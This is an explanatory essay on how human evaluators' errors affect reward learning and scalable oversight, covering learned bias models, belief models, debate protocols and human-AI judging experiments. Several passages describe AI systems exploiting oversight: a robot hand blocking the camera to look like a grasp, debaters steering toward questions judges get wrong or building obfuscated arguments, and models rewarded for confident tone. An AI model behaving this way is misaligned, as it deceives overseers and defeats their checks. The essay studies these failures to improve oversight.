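Naming biases in advance fails when a person's actual bias is not on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that can explain mistakes only by impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

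Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this is impossible without further assumptions, so Shah's team assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This prevents the program from fitting a different planner to every case, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account, in which the person seeks the lowest reward everywhere.

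They tried two ways of excluding the reversed account. The first was to assume that the person plans nearly optimally, a looser version of noisy rationality. The network learned to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusted to the person's behaviour while the program inferred her rewards. The second was to assume that researchers know what the person wanted in some tasks. The network learned how she plans from those tasks, and the program used this to infer her rewards in the others.

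The test used twelve simulated people. One planned perfectly, five had different biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. Each produced 8,000 policies on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The known-reward method received the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

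| What the program assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| She plans nearly perfectly, and the network learns the details | 86.4% |
| Her rewards are known in 7,000 tasks, and the network learns her planning from them | 89.5% |
| She plans the same way everywhere, and nothing else | 2.6% |

Learning the bias therefore did better on average than assuming a wrong one. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the network was a poor planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning procedure, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the known-reward method. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning biases.

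The detailed results suggest a more favourable verdict on the learning methods. The exact procedure, which has no bias built in, scored at least 87% for every simulated person who acted without noise. It scored under 9% for two of the noisy ones, and its average of 71.9% was well below both learning methods. An exact planner was better mainly when the simulated people acted consistently.

These experiments used small planning networks from 2019 and simulated people, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current systems. The table's bottom row is of more lasting interest because it shows what happens when a program learns both the planner and the rewards with almost nothing to constrain them.

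### How wrong a model of people can be

No model of people will be exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model of a person and any record of actions, there is a possible person who matches the model as closely as one likes, in every situation and under every reward function, but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

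In the proof, this other person has a strange habit that involves exactly the actions on record. Suppose the record contains a single press at 0.7 of full force, and a person with one unusual goal is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to press within a tiny interval around 0.7. If the interval is narrow enough, the habit barely changes her overall behaviour, so the model still counts as nearly correct. But a press at 0.7 is overwhelming evidence of the unusual goal, and a program that relies on the model misses that evidence.

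Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and their encouraging theorem excludes them with a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of an option has made an action less attractive to a person, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

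The left side is the expected squared error in the numbers that define the reward function. $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choice probabilities, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when her choices respond more sharply to what she values. With $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.01$, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving $D$ halves that limit.

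Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for particular biases, but the bounds can be far too loose to be reassuring. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward by 0.89 for each step of delay, while the model uses 0.9. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula allows $D$ to be as high as 9.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this formula. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. A program had to infer where the pad was from how they played. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into a model of near-perfect play, the inferred position steadily approached the true one. But the blend moved straight from a wrong model to the right one. Researchers who don't already know the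 right model have to improve theirs by guesswork, and the inferred reward may improve less steadily.

The kind of error matters as well as its size, because inference based on the Boltzmann formula still works under some departures that make inference assuming perfect choice fail.

The encouraging theorem doesn't cover the case that causes the most trouble in RLHF. Strong log-concavity requires a person's choices to depend on every part of her reward function. If an evaluator can't see a security hole, she makes the same choices whether she minds security holes a little or a lot. No positive value of $c$ then satisfies the condition, and the theorem sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the program had the right model of the person, so the theorem doesn't cover cases in which several reward functions would fit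 the data equally well.

A policy can behave badly even when the inferred reward is close to the true one. Hong and colleagues don't bound a policy's performance, because some environments magnify small differences between the two rewards. Selecting strongly for high scores can magnify them too, as it did with the evaluator who judged 98% of random pairs correctly.

### Modelling what an evaluator thinks she sees

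An evaluator who misses a security hole may have sensible values but a false belief about the program. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose to model such beliefs. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could treat their approval as evidence that they wanted the ball grasped, and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the view.

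A *belief model* describes both the features an output has and the features the evaluator believes it has. Lang and Forré assume that the output's value to her is a weighted sum of its features, where each weight expresses how much she likes or dislikes that feature. Her rating is the same sum over the features she believes are present. A developer with the right belief model can infer the weights from her ratings and apply them to the features actually present. If the ratings don't determine every weight, the result has *ambiguity*, meaning that different return functions (assignments of total value to whole outputs) fit the same ratings.

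No developer has an exact list of the features an evaluator thinks in, but Lang and Forré prove that the developer may not need one. A belief model *covers* the evaluator's true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true one can produce. Suppose an evaluator thinks about software in terms of "risk", while the developer's model has separate features for data loss and downtime. If risk always equals twice the data loss plus the downtime, her weight of −3 on risk corresponds exactly to −6 on data loss and −3 on downtime. According to the covering theorem, if a covering model has no ambiguity, any weights in it that reproduce her ratings also give every output its true value.

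"Twice the data loss plus the downtime" is a *linear translation* from the model's features into the evaluator's. A model covers the true model if the same linear translation works both for what outputs contain and for what the evaluator believes they contain. The developer doesn't need to find this translation.

The drawback of covering is that a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one and may be more so. If data loss and downtime were equally severe in every program she rated, a weight of −9 on data loss alone would fit her ratings just as well. Other knowledge about her values can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Lang and Forré give the example of a toy world with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. The ambiguity disappears if the model assumes that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, and otherwise remains.

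To build a covering model in practice, Lang and Forré would use two versions of a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The model's internal activations serve as the features. A very capable version represents what the whole output contains, and a second version represents only what the evaluator would notice. The developer fits weights that predict her ratings from the second version's activations, then applies the same weights to the capable version's activations. If the method works, her dislike of the security holes she notices carries over to the ones she misses.

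Some evidence supports the assumption that a linear translation exists. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying the inside of neural networks, use a linear map to turn activations into concepts that people can interpret. But the translation would have to be exact, and Lang and Forré get exactness by assuming an extremely capable model. To represent whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture, is true, the model would need to contain the correct answer.

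Lang and Forré call the step that makes the second version match the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, train it further to do so, or use a less capable copy saved earlier in training. However, a model may imitate a person in its output while its activations still represent what the person would miss. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. They also cite a more hopeful result from Centaur, a model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments, whose activations help to predict people's brain activity during the same tasks. If the developer uses an earlier copy, its gaps in knowledge may differ from the evaluator's.

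The proposal is most plausible when the evaluator's only limitation is that she can't see part of the output. The developer can then show the second version exactly what she saw, and nobody has to simulate her understanding.

Lang and Forré offer proofs and worked examples but no experiments. They suggest testing the method on simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, and comparing it with ordinary RLHF when part of the output is hidden. They also suggest using sparse autoencoders to check whether the second version represents the features that people notice. Comparisons between outputs, the usual feedback in RLHF, would weaken the guarantee because they determine an output's score only up to a constant. This constant may matter with the activations of real models.

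Even a perfect belief model can't recover a value that never affects the ratings. An evaluator's ratings can show how much she minds a flaw only if she sometimes believes it is present, or if the developer has other knowledge of her values. The method can therefore extend her judgement from flaws she notices to similar ones she misses, but if she never notices a certain kind of flaw, her ratings are consistent with a return function that rewards it.

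### Predicting judgements and labelling mistakes

All these methods learn from data about people, so they face Christiano's objection that predicting people's choices doesn't show which choices are mistakes. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the version in the bottom row of the table predicted 72.4% of the simulated perfect planner's moves on new maps, more than any other version, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of what was available. The exact planning procedure predicted 25.7% of the moves and earned 98.1%. The 25.7% is low partly because several moves are often equally good, which makes the choice between them hard to predict. Even so, a researcher who picked the version that predicted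 best would have got one of the worst accounts of what the simulated person wanted.

Identifying which judgements are mistakes requires something besides predictive success. Lang and Forré's proposal uses the capable model's reading of the output, and treats the evaluator as wrong wherever her simulated beliefs differ from it. This is reasonable for facts, such as whether a program leaks passwords, as long as the capable model gets them right. Errors in what she appears to value are harder to catch. If she takes fluency as a sign of accuracy and the belief model leaves out that inference, the fitted weights will represent fluency as something she wants for its own sake.

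A defender of error models can reply that people already agree on many mistakes. The evaluator who withdraws her approval when she learns about the leaked passwords, for example, has labelled her own mistake. A few such cases may be enough for a program to learn how evaluators go wrong and correct their other judgements.

This reply is strong against the degenerate accounts. If a person plans the same way everywhere, a single task in which she clearly got what she wanted is evidence against the theory that she always seeks the opposite of what she wants. Shah and colleagues got most of the benefit without known cases, by starting the network near a perfect planner, which raised the average score from 2.6% to 86.4%.

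It is less clear whether a few cases can decide between plausible accounts, such as whether an evaluator wants fluency or mistakes it for accuracy. The known-reward experiment comes closest to testing this, but it used known rewards for seven of every eight tasks. Those tasks also came from the same random process as the others, and the simulated person had the same bias in all tasks. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant bias very strong, because real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

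Applied to evaluators, the reply assumes that they go wrong in the same way on outputs nobody can judge as on outputs where somebody has caught the error. Suppose a confident tone adds one point to a rating in the agreed cases, but three points on harder subjects, where evaluators can't check the content and may rely more on tone. Subtracting one point from every confident answer would still leave a bias of two points, enough to put a confident wrong answer ahead of a hesitant right one that deserves a rating 1.5 points higher. The correction is worth having because it removes a third of the bias, but a model trained on the corrected ratings would still learn to sound confident.

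The agreed cases are also a skewed sample, because they include an error only if somebody noticed it. How much this matters depends on why people make the errors. If evaluators miss security holes in both short and long programs because their attention lapses, then short programs that experts can check completely are a good guide to long ones. But some holes arise only from the interaction of parts thousands of lines apart. Short programs contain no such holes, so a correction learned from them could pass every test on short programs and still fail on long ones.

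## Oversight methods that tolerate some human error

Developers can try to avoid the questions that cause evaluators' errors instead of correcting the errors. A person who can't judge a ten-thousand-line program may still judge almost any single line correctly. If an oversight method relies on questions that small, and still works when a few answers are wrong, developers don't have to work out which judgements express values and which are mistakes. They only have to assume that people usually answer such questions well. This is still a normative assumption, because someone has to say what answering well means, but it is far weaker than the assumptions needed to model human error.

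### Small questions and opposing debaters

*Decomposition* means splitting a hard question into easier ones, and splitting those again until a person can answer each piece. The full tree of pieces is usually far too large for people to work through, so they need a way to choose which pieces to check. One way is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the points on which they disagree determine which pieces are checked.

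*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with software. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

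If training rewards the winner, the author does best by writing code that survives such challenges, as long as people answer the final questions correctly. If people make systematic errors, a debater can learn to end its arguments on questions they reliably get wrong.

### Allowing for a fixed share of wrong answers

Irving addresses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). He starts from a model that researchers use to prove theorems about debate. In this model, a *verifier machine* $M$ is a procedure that would settle the disputed question if running it in full were practical. It is typically a tree of questions, with people answering the ones at the ends of the branches. The model represents these people as a *human oracle* $H$, which takes a question and returns an answer, and may answer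 the same question differently each time. Debate is a way to get $M$'s answer while skipping most of the tree.

Even a perfect shortcut helps only if it leads to a safe verdict, so $M$ has to reach safe verdicts from the answers people actually give. If people systematically get some questions wrong, $M$ has to use other questions instead. Irving considers this a demanding requirement. Designers are more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones. He therefore adds an assumption about people and a new rule for the debate.

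The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which. The fraction is relative to a distribution $\mu$, which says how often each question comes up. The rule applies to a debate between a proposer, which defends a claim, and a critic, which tries to refute it. The critic chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate puts one of them to a person, the critic may replace the person's answer with any other. If $R(x) = 1$ means that question $x$ is in the set, the critic has to respect the limit

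$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \le \varepsilon$$

Allowing the critic to falsify evidence lets it correct human errors. Suppose the proposer defends a false claim and can win only because people get certain questions wrong. Those questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, so the critic can choose exactly that set and substitute the right answers. The debate then runs as if people made no mistakes, and the false claim loses.

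The critic can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so even a true claim needs an argument that still works despite those errors. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win if and only if some argument for its claim is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and there are 1,000 equally common questions about a payment program, so the critic can overwrite the answers to ten. The proposer claims that the program never leaks card numbers. Its whole argument rests on one security engineer's "yes" when asked whether a certain function encrypts the numbers before saving them. The critic changes her "yes" to "no", and the claim fails even if she was right.

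Now suppose the proposer has eleven arguments for the same conclusion, each sufficient by itself and each depending on a different answer. One is that the program never holds a complete card number, and another is that the server cannot send data to outside addresses. The critic can block only ten of them, so the remaining argument establishes the claim.

The claim would fail with ten routes. It would also fail with eleven if they all relied on the same engineer's answer to the same question, because changing that answer would block them all. Longer routes don't help, since a route that needs three answers fails when the critic changes any one of them. The critic could not change the answer to a question that made up 2% of the total, so an argument resting on that question alone would survive. In general, the claim survives if every set of questions that would block all the routes makes up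 more than 1% of the total.

The rule deliberately gives up some true claims, because a designer who doesn't know where people err can't tell an argument that rests on one right answer from one that rests on one wrong answer. It also relies on the critic to recognise the errors, which a critic with unlimited computing power could do in theory. When the debaters' computing power is limited, Irving expects the rule could protect only against errors that fall into sets with an efficient description, and he isn't confident about how much would still hold.

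### One per cent of which questions?

Irving calls his own protocol misleading until someone specifies the question distribution $\mu$. One candidate is the *natural distribution* of questions that people normally receive. Another is the *induced distribution* of questions that debaters ask people once trained to win.

Evaluators' error rate in a debate can be much higher than their error rate in everyday work. Suppose security engineers correctly answer 99% of the questions they meet at work, and all their errors concern timing bugs, in which two processes interfere with each other. A proposer rewarded for winning the debate will learn to make arguments that depend on timing bugs. Eventually, the engineers may see only questions about timing bugs and get every one wrong. Choosing the best-looking of a thousand outputs can exploit an evaluator's rare errors in the same way.

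Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions does not by itself make debate safe. His overwriting rule only partly helps. If designers apply the 1% limit to natural questions, the critic may be able to change every answer about timing bugs. A capable critic can then correct the engineers' mistakes, but it can also defeat any true claim that depends on timing. This could be a serious problem, because debates about advanced technology may depend mostly on questions that rarely come up in ordinary life. If designers instead apply the limit to the questions actually asked, the critic can change only one answer in 100, while the engineers get nearly all of them wrong. The assumption about people is then false, and false claims can win.

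Designers can learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. They would still need to know how often people err on the induced distribution, which is hard to measure when nobody else has the right answers.

### Saving a copy of the critic

Even with $\mu$ settled, the critic can't write out its set because there are far too many possible questions. Designers also can't let it decide case by case, because it could then overwrite whichever answers hurt it. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, a technique Barnes and Christiano introduced in *Debate update* to deal with ambiguous language. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so the debater can't adjust its meaning to suit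 what came later.

In Irving's version, the organisers give the critic the disputed question and then save a copy of the critic. The copy serves as the classifier $R$, because the organisers can show it any question and ask whether the critic would overwrite the answer. They restore the copy to its saved state each time, so its decisions cannot depend on earlier ones. Before the debate, they test it on questions drawn from $\mu$. If the limit is 1%, a copy at the limit would select about 50 of 5,000 questions, so one that selected 150 would be easy to catch. During the debate, the critic may change an answer only if the copy selects that question. The proposer can also see the copy's decisions and look for a route through questions that the copy does not select.

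The difficulty is that, before the debate begins, the copy needs a good policy for every question that might come up. Irving suggests building the policy gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question, so the 1% can't simply be divided among them.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, raised a more basic objection to the proposal. He imagined replacing people with a *halting oracle*, a device that always correctly reports whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. The debate is about whether one particular program stops, and $\mu$ gives every program equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one, so the critic can overwrite all the oracle's relevant answers. The proposer can then win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle.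 Wei Dai wasn't sure how well the analogy applies to people, and he noted that the analogy assumes the critic picks its set after hearing the question, as it does with the saved copy.

The analogy seems to apply fairly well if $\mu$ covers everything people might be asked, since the evidence for almost any specific claim comes from a very small part of human knowledge. The payment example avoided the objection only because all 1,000 of its questions were about one program. Designers could narrow $\mu$ in the same way for every debate, but a kind of question that people get wrong might make up 0.1% of all questions and 30% of those about a particular program. A limit of 1% would then be far too low.

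### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had already seen how much that assumption matters when they ran debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors, but no known method can find them efficiently. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can split the claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number $X$ and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false but not which one, because knowing that would amount to progress in factoring the number. If the judge asks for more detail,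 the dishonest debater splits the range again.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, since the honest debater can explain why testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They found it harder to tell honest from dishonest arguments on the physics questions they studied, and they describe a general recipe for making dishonest ones. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, about five in ten will be false, and the debater can use those to argue for nearly anything.

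Checking a few steps rarely exposes such an argument. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. Usually, every step she checks is sound, while one debater insists that there must be a flaw somewhere and the other denies it. She would see much the same if the argument were honest and the objection dishonest.

Honest arguments are often long, because an expert can recognise the right answer through long experience but has to justify it to a layperson in small steps. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments. Each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step for the honest side to win. They concluded that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct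 unless they contain many flaws. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

Obfuscation also weakens Irving's overwriting rule, because a critic that can detect a false claim but can't identify which answers are wrong can't select the ones to overwrite.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns probabilities to the subclaims and to combinations of them. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it further in the next round. The prover earns reward if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and a person judges the last subclaim directly.

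Suppose the prover splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, but gives a 0% chance that all 100 are true. To score well, the prover would have to identify a subclaim for which 99% is badly wrong, and it can't because it can't identify the false one either.

But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities when all 100 subclaims are true. An honest prover could then object only that each estimate was one percentage point too low, even though the estimator had the main claim completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called *$\rho$-stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each answer has at most a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\delta$ of being wrong, however the errors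 are coordinated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If 80 of 120 studies are favourable, it takes 20 reversals to remove the majority. Choosing those 20 at random gives each favourable study a 25% chance of reversal and always changes the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4. In the argument with 100 subclaims, a single error at a random place gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being wrong and also always changes the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 100. Mathematical proofs tend to resemble the second case, and the researchers suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

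They also assume that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might arise. Their main theorem then has two parts. Let $V$ be the prover's total reward, $\rho$ the stability parameter and $d$ the depth of the argument. On nearly all questions, an honest prover can secure

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator. And for any prover that answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, there is an estimator that holds its average reward to

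$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{p}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover that is right half the time can't count on more than 0.008 plus the margin. Training for reward therefore favours correct answers.

The second part doesn't depend on stability. If the only available arguments are unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe. Irving's overwriting rule involves the same tradeoff, because it also gives up true claims that would lose their support if a few answers changed.

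The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody can run the procedure in the proof because it needs the right answers at every step. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. At ten subclaims this factor is more than a billion, so the guarantee suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, then joined the paper as coauthors for the July 2026 revision.

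More importantly, the theorem assumes the person's answer in the last round is correct. If people systematically misjudge the final subclaims, the prover is rewarded for agreeing with their mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will reduce. Irving's rule addresses such error but assumes unlimited debaters, and he left open whether the two approaches can be combined.

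### Do people catch more errors with help?

All these protocols rely on people to answer the small questions mostly correctly while AI systems try to influence them. A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave one reason for optimism, because people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they led to a right answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one. People did best when they didn't consult the model at all.

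This suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A team can outscore both of its members this way without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, as long as the person knows some things that the model doesn't. Suppose a person is sure of 20% of the answers and the model gets 70% right on every kind of question. Together they score 76%. If the model gets 99% right, the person adds only 0.2 percentage points.

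The transcripts don't prove this explanation, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more errors. The pattern also didn't appear in the other half of the original experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story they had not read. So the explanation probably accounts for some of the gains on factual questions but none on the stories.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who talked to it 69%. Another group also read a short argument for each option and scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

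The main experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after some 1,700 hours of research in total, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

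On average, people trusted GPT-4's answer more after researching it, even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller in those cases. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation. The suggested points were part of the problem, because experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These results come from old models, lay judges and simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues say that they reveal little about more sophisticated methods such as debate over several rounds. But Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety. With the kinds of assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.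 This is a problem for any method that relies on a small $\varepsilon$, because people can make fewer errors overall while the remaining errors are concentrated in cases where the AI is wrong, and oversight depends on people being right in those cases.

How much people trust an AI assistant can depend on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

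*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for debate, from five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of "mirror life", in three short turns each. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Combining several people's judgements after a debate, and giving confident ones more weight, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

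The judges improved, but they started below the 50% that random guessing would get, so much of the gain came from undoing misconceptions. Even afterwards they were wrong on more than 40% of questions, compared with 1% in the payment example. Trained judges who could ask questions and look things up would probably do better than people who read one short exchange. The baseline was also weak, because the lone adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed people who consulted a leading model that had not been assigned an answer to defend.

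Using AI models as judges would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate made some models more accurate and others less. AI judges can also err mostly in one direction. In 14 of the 20 settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of a wrong answer, which is the error a dishonest proposer needs the judge to make.

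Most experiments on oversight check only whether the judge's verdict is right. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *FindTheFlaws* (2026), few check whether a judge who rejects a faulty answer has found the fault. A judge who rejects an insecure program because its layout is untidy is counted as correct, but she would approve the same program if its author tidied the layout and left the security hole.

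## Whether training generalises to what people want or to what they approve

Suppose developers train a model on the verdicts of a judge who usually rejects insecure programs but sometimes mistakes tidiness for security. The model might learn to write tidy programs, or it might learn to write secure ones because it already knows what a security hole is and most of the verdicts fit that concept. Researchers who expect the second outcome think that mostly correct labels are enough to show a capable model what people mean. This is a third response to human error, besides modelling it and designing oversight that tolerates it.

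### Pointing at what a model already knows

This view depends on *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before developers train it on anyone's ratings. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The evaluator's labels then only have to *elicit* that ability, not teach it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as the typical assumption in the field. RLHF can draw on the same ability, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model.

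Suppose a reviewer labels 100 programs as secure or insecure and wrongly marks four as secure because their security holes are deep inside long files. A model trained from scratch could learn any of countless rules from these labels. A pretrained model already has something like the concept of a security hole, which fits the other 96 labels, so it may learn to apply that concept and treat the four as mistakes.

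Matthew Barnett drew a broader conclusion from GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). His essay is about the *value identification problem*, the problem of specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to use. Barnett recalls that researchers at Yudkowsky's institute expected this to be hard because human values are complicated. One of them illustrated the danger with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4 generally did what users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the function.

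In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that GPT-4's answers matter because anyone can read and use them, whereas a system that understood human values but didn't express them would be no help. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values. He grants that it might merely predict human morality, but finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of machine-learning models do. He also thinks that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it.

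Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve. He thinks the hard part is getting the right goal into the system's preferences. Other commenters disagreed about how much Barnett's function would help with that. One summed up the optimistic case as a very short program that queries GPT about what's good. A critic answered that a program to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Defenders replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model inside the system can use all the information the system has.

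The defenders have a point about context, but Barnett's own standard limits his argument. He asks for a function about as good as an average person's judgement, and considers a higher standard unreasonable. Such a function would have prevented the flood in the Mickey Mouse example, but it would miss the security holes that an average person misses, and a system that searched hard for high scores could exploit them. We can't tell from GPT-4's answers to everyday moral questions whether a model would do better, because on those questions people mostly approve what they want.

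### Pretraining as a normative assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine anyone's values, and text is a kind of behaviour. Inferring values from text therefore also requires a normative assumption. Pretraining may supply it, so what Barnett describes could be consistent with their theorems.

Their simplicity prior measured the length of programs written from scratch. Inside a pretrained model, a description of a goal can be much shorter because it can refer to concepts the model already has. As one commenter on Barnett's essay put it, the relevant quantity is the complexity of an objective *conditional on the world model*. For example, a pointer to a model's existing concept of honesty might be short even though a complete definition of honesty would be very long.

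Text also contains many judgements about which choices were mistakes. Chess commentators mark blunders, people apologise for sending the wrong file, and courts decide whether a driver was careless or meant to hit someone. To predict such text well, a model has to give "she overlooked the bishop" a higher probability than "she wanted to lose her queen". So millions of writers have, in effect, supplied the judgements about planners that Armstrong and Mindermann said somebody has to make.

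A perverse population could have written the same text, so a developer who relies on it still assumes that people who call a choice a mistake are usually right. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, which is enough to dismiss accounts in which the chess player meant to lose.
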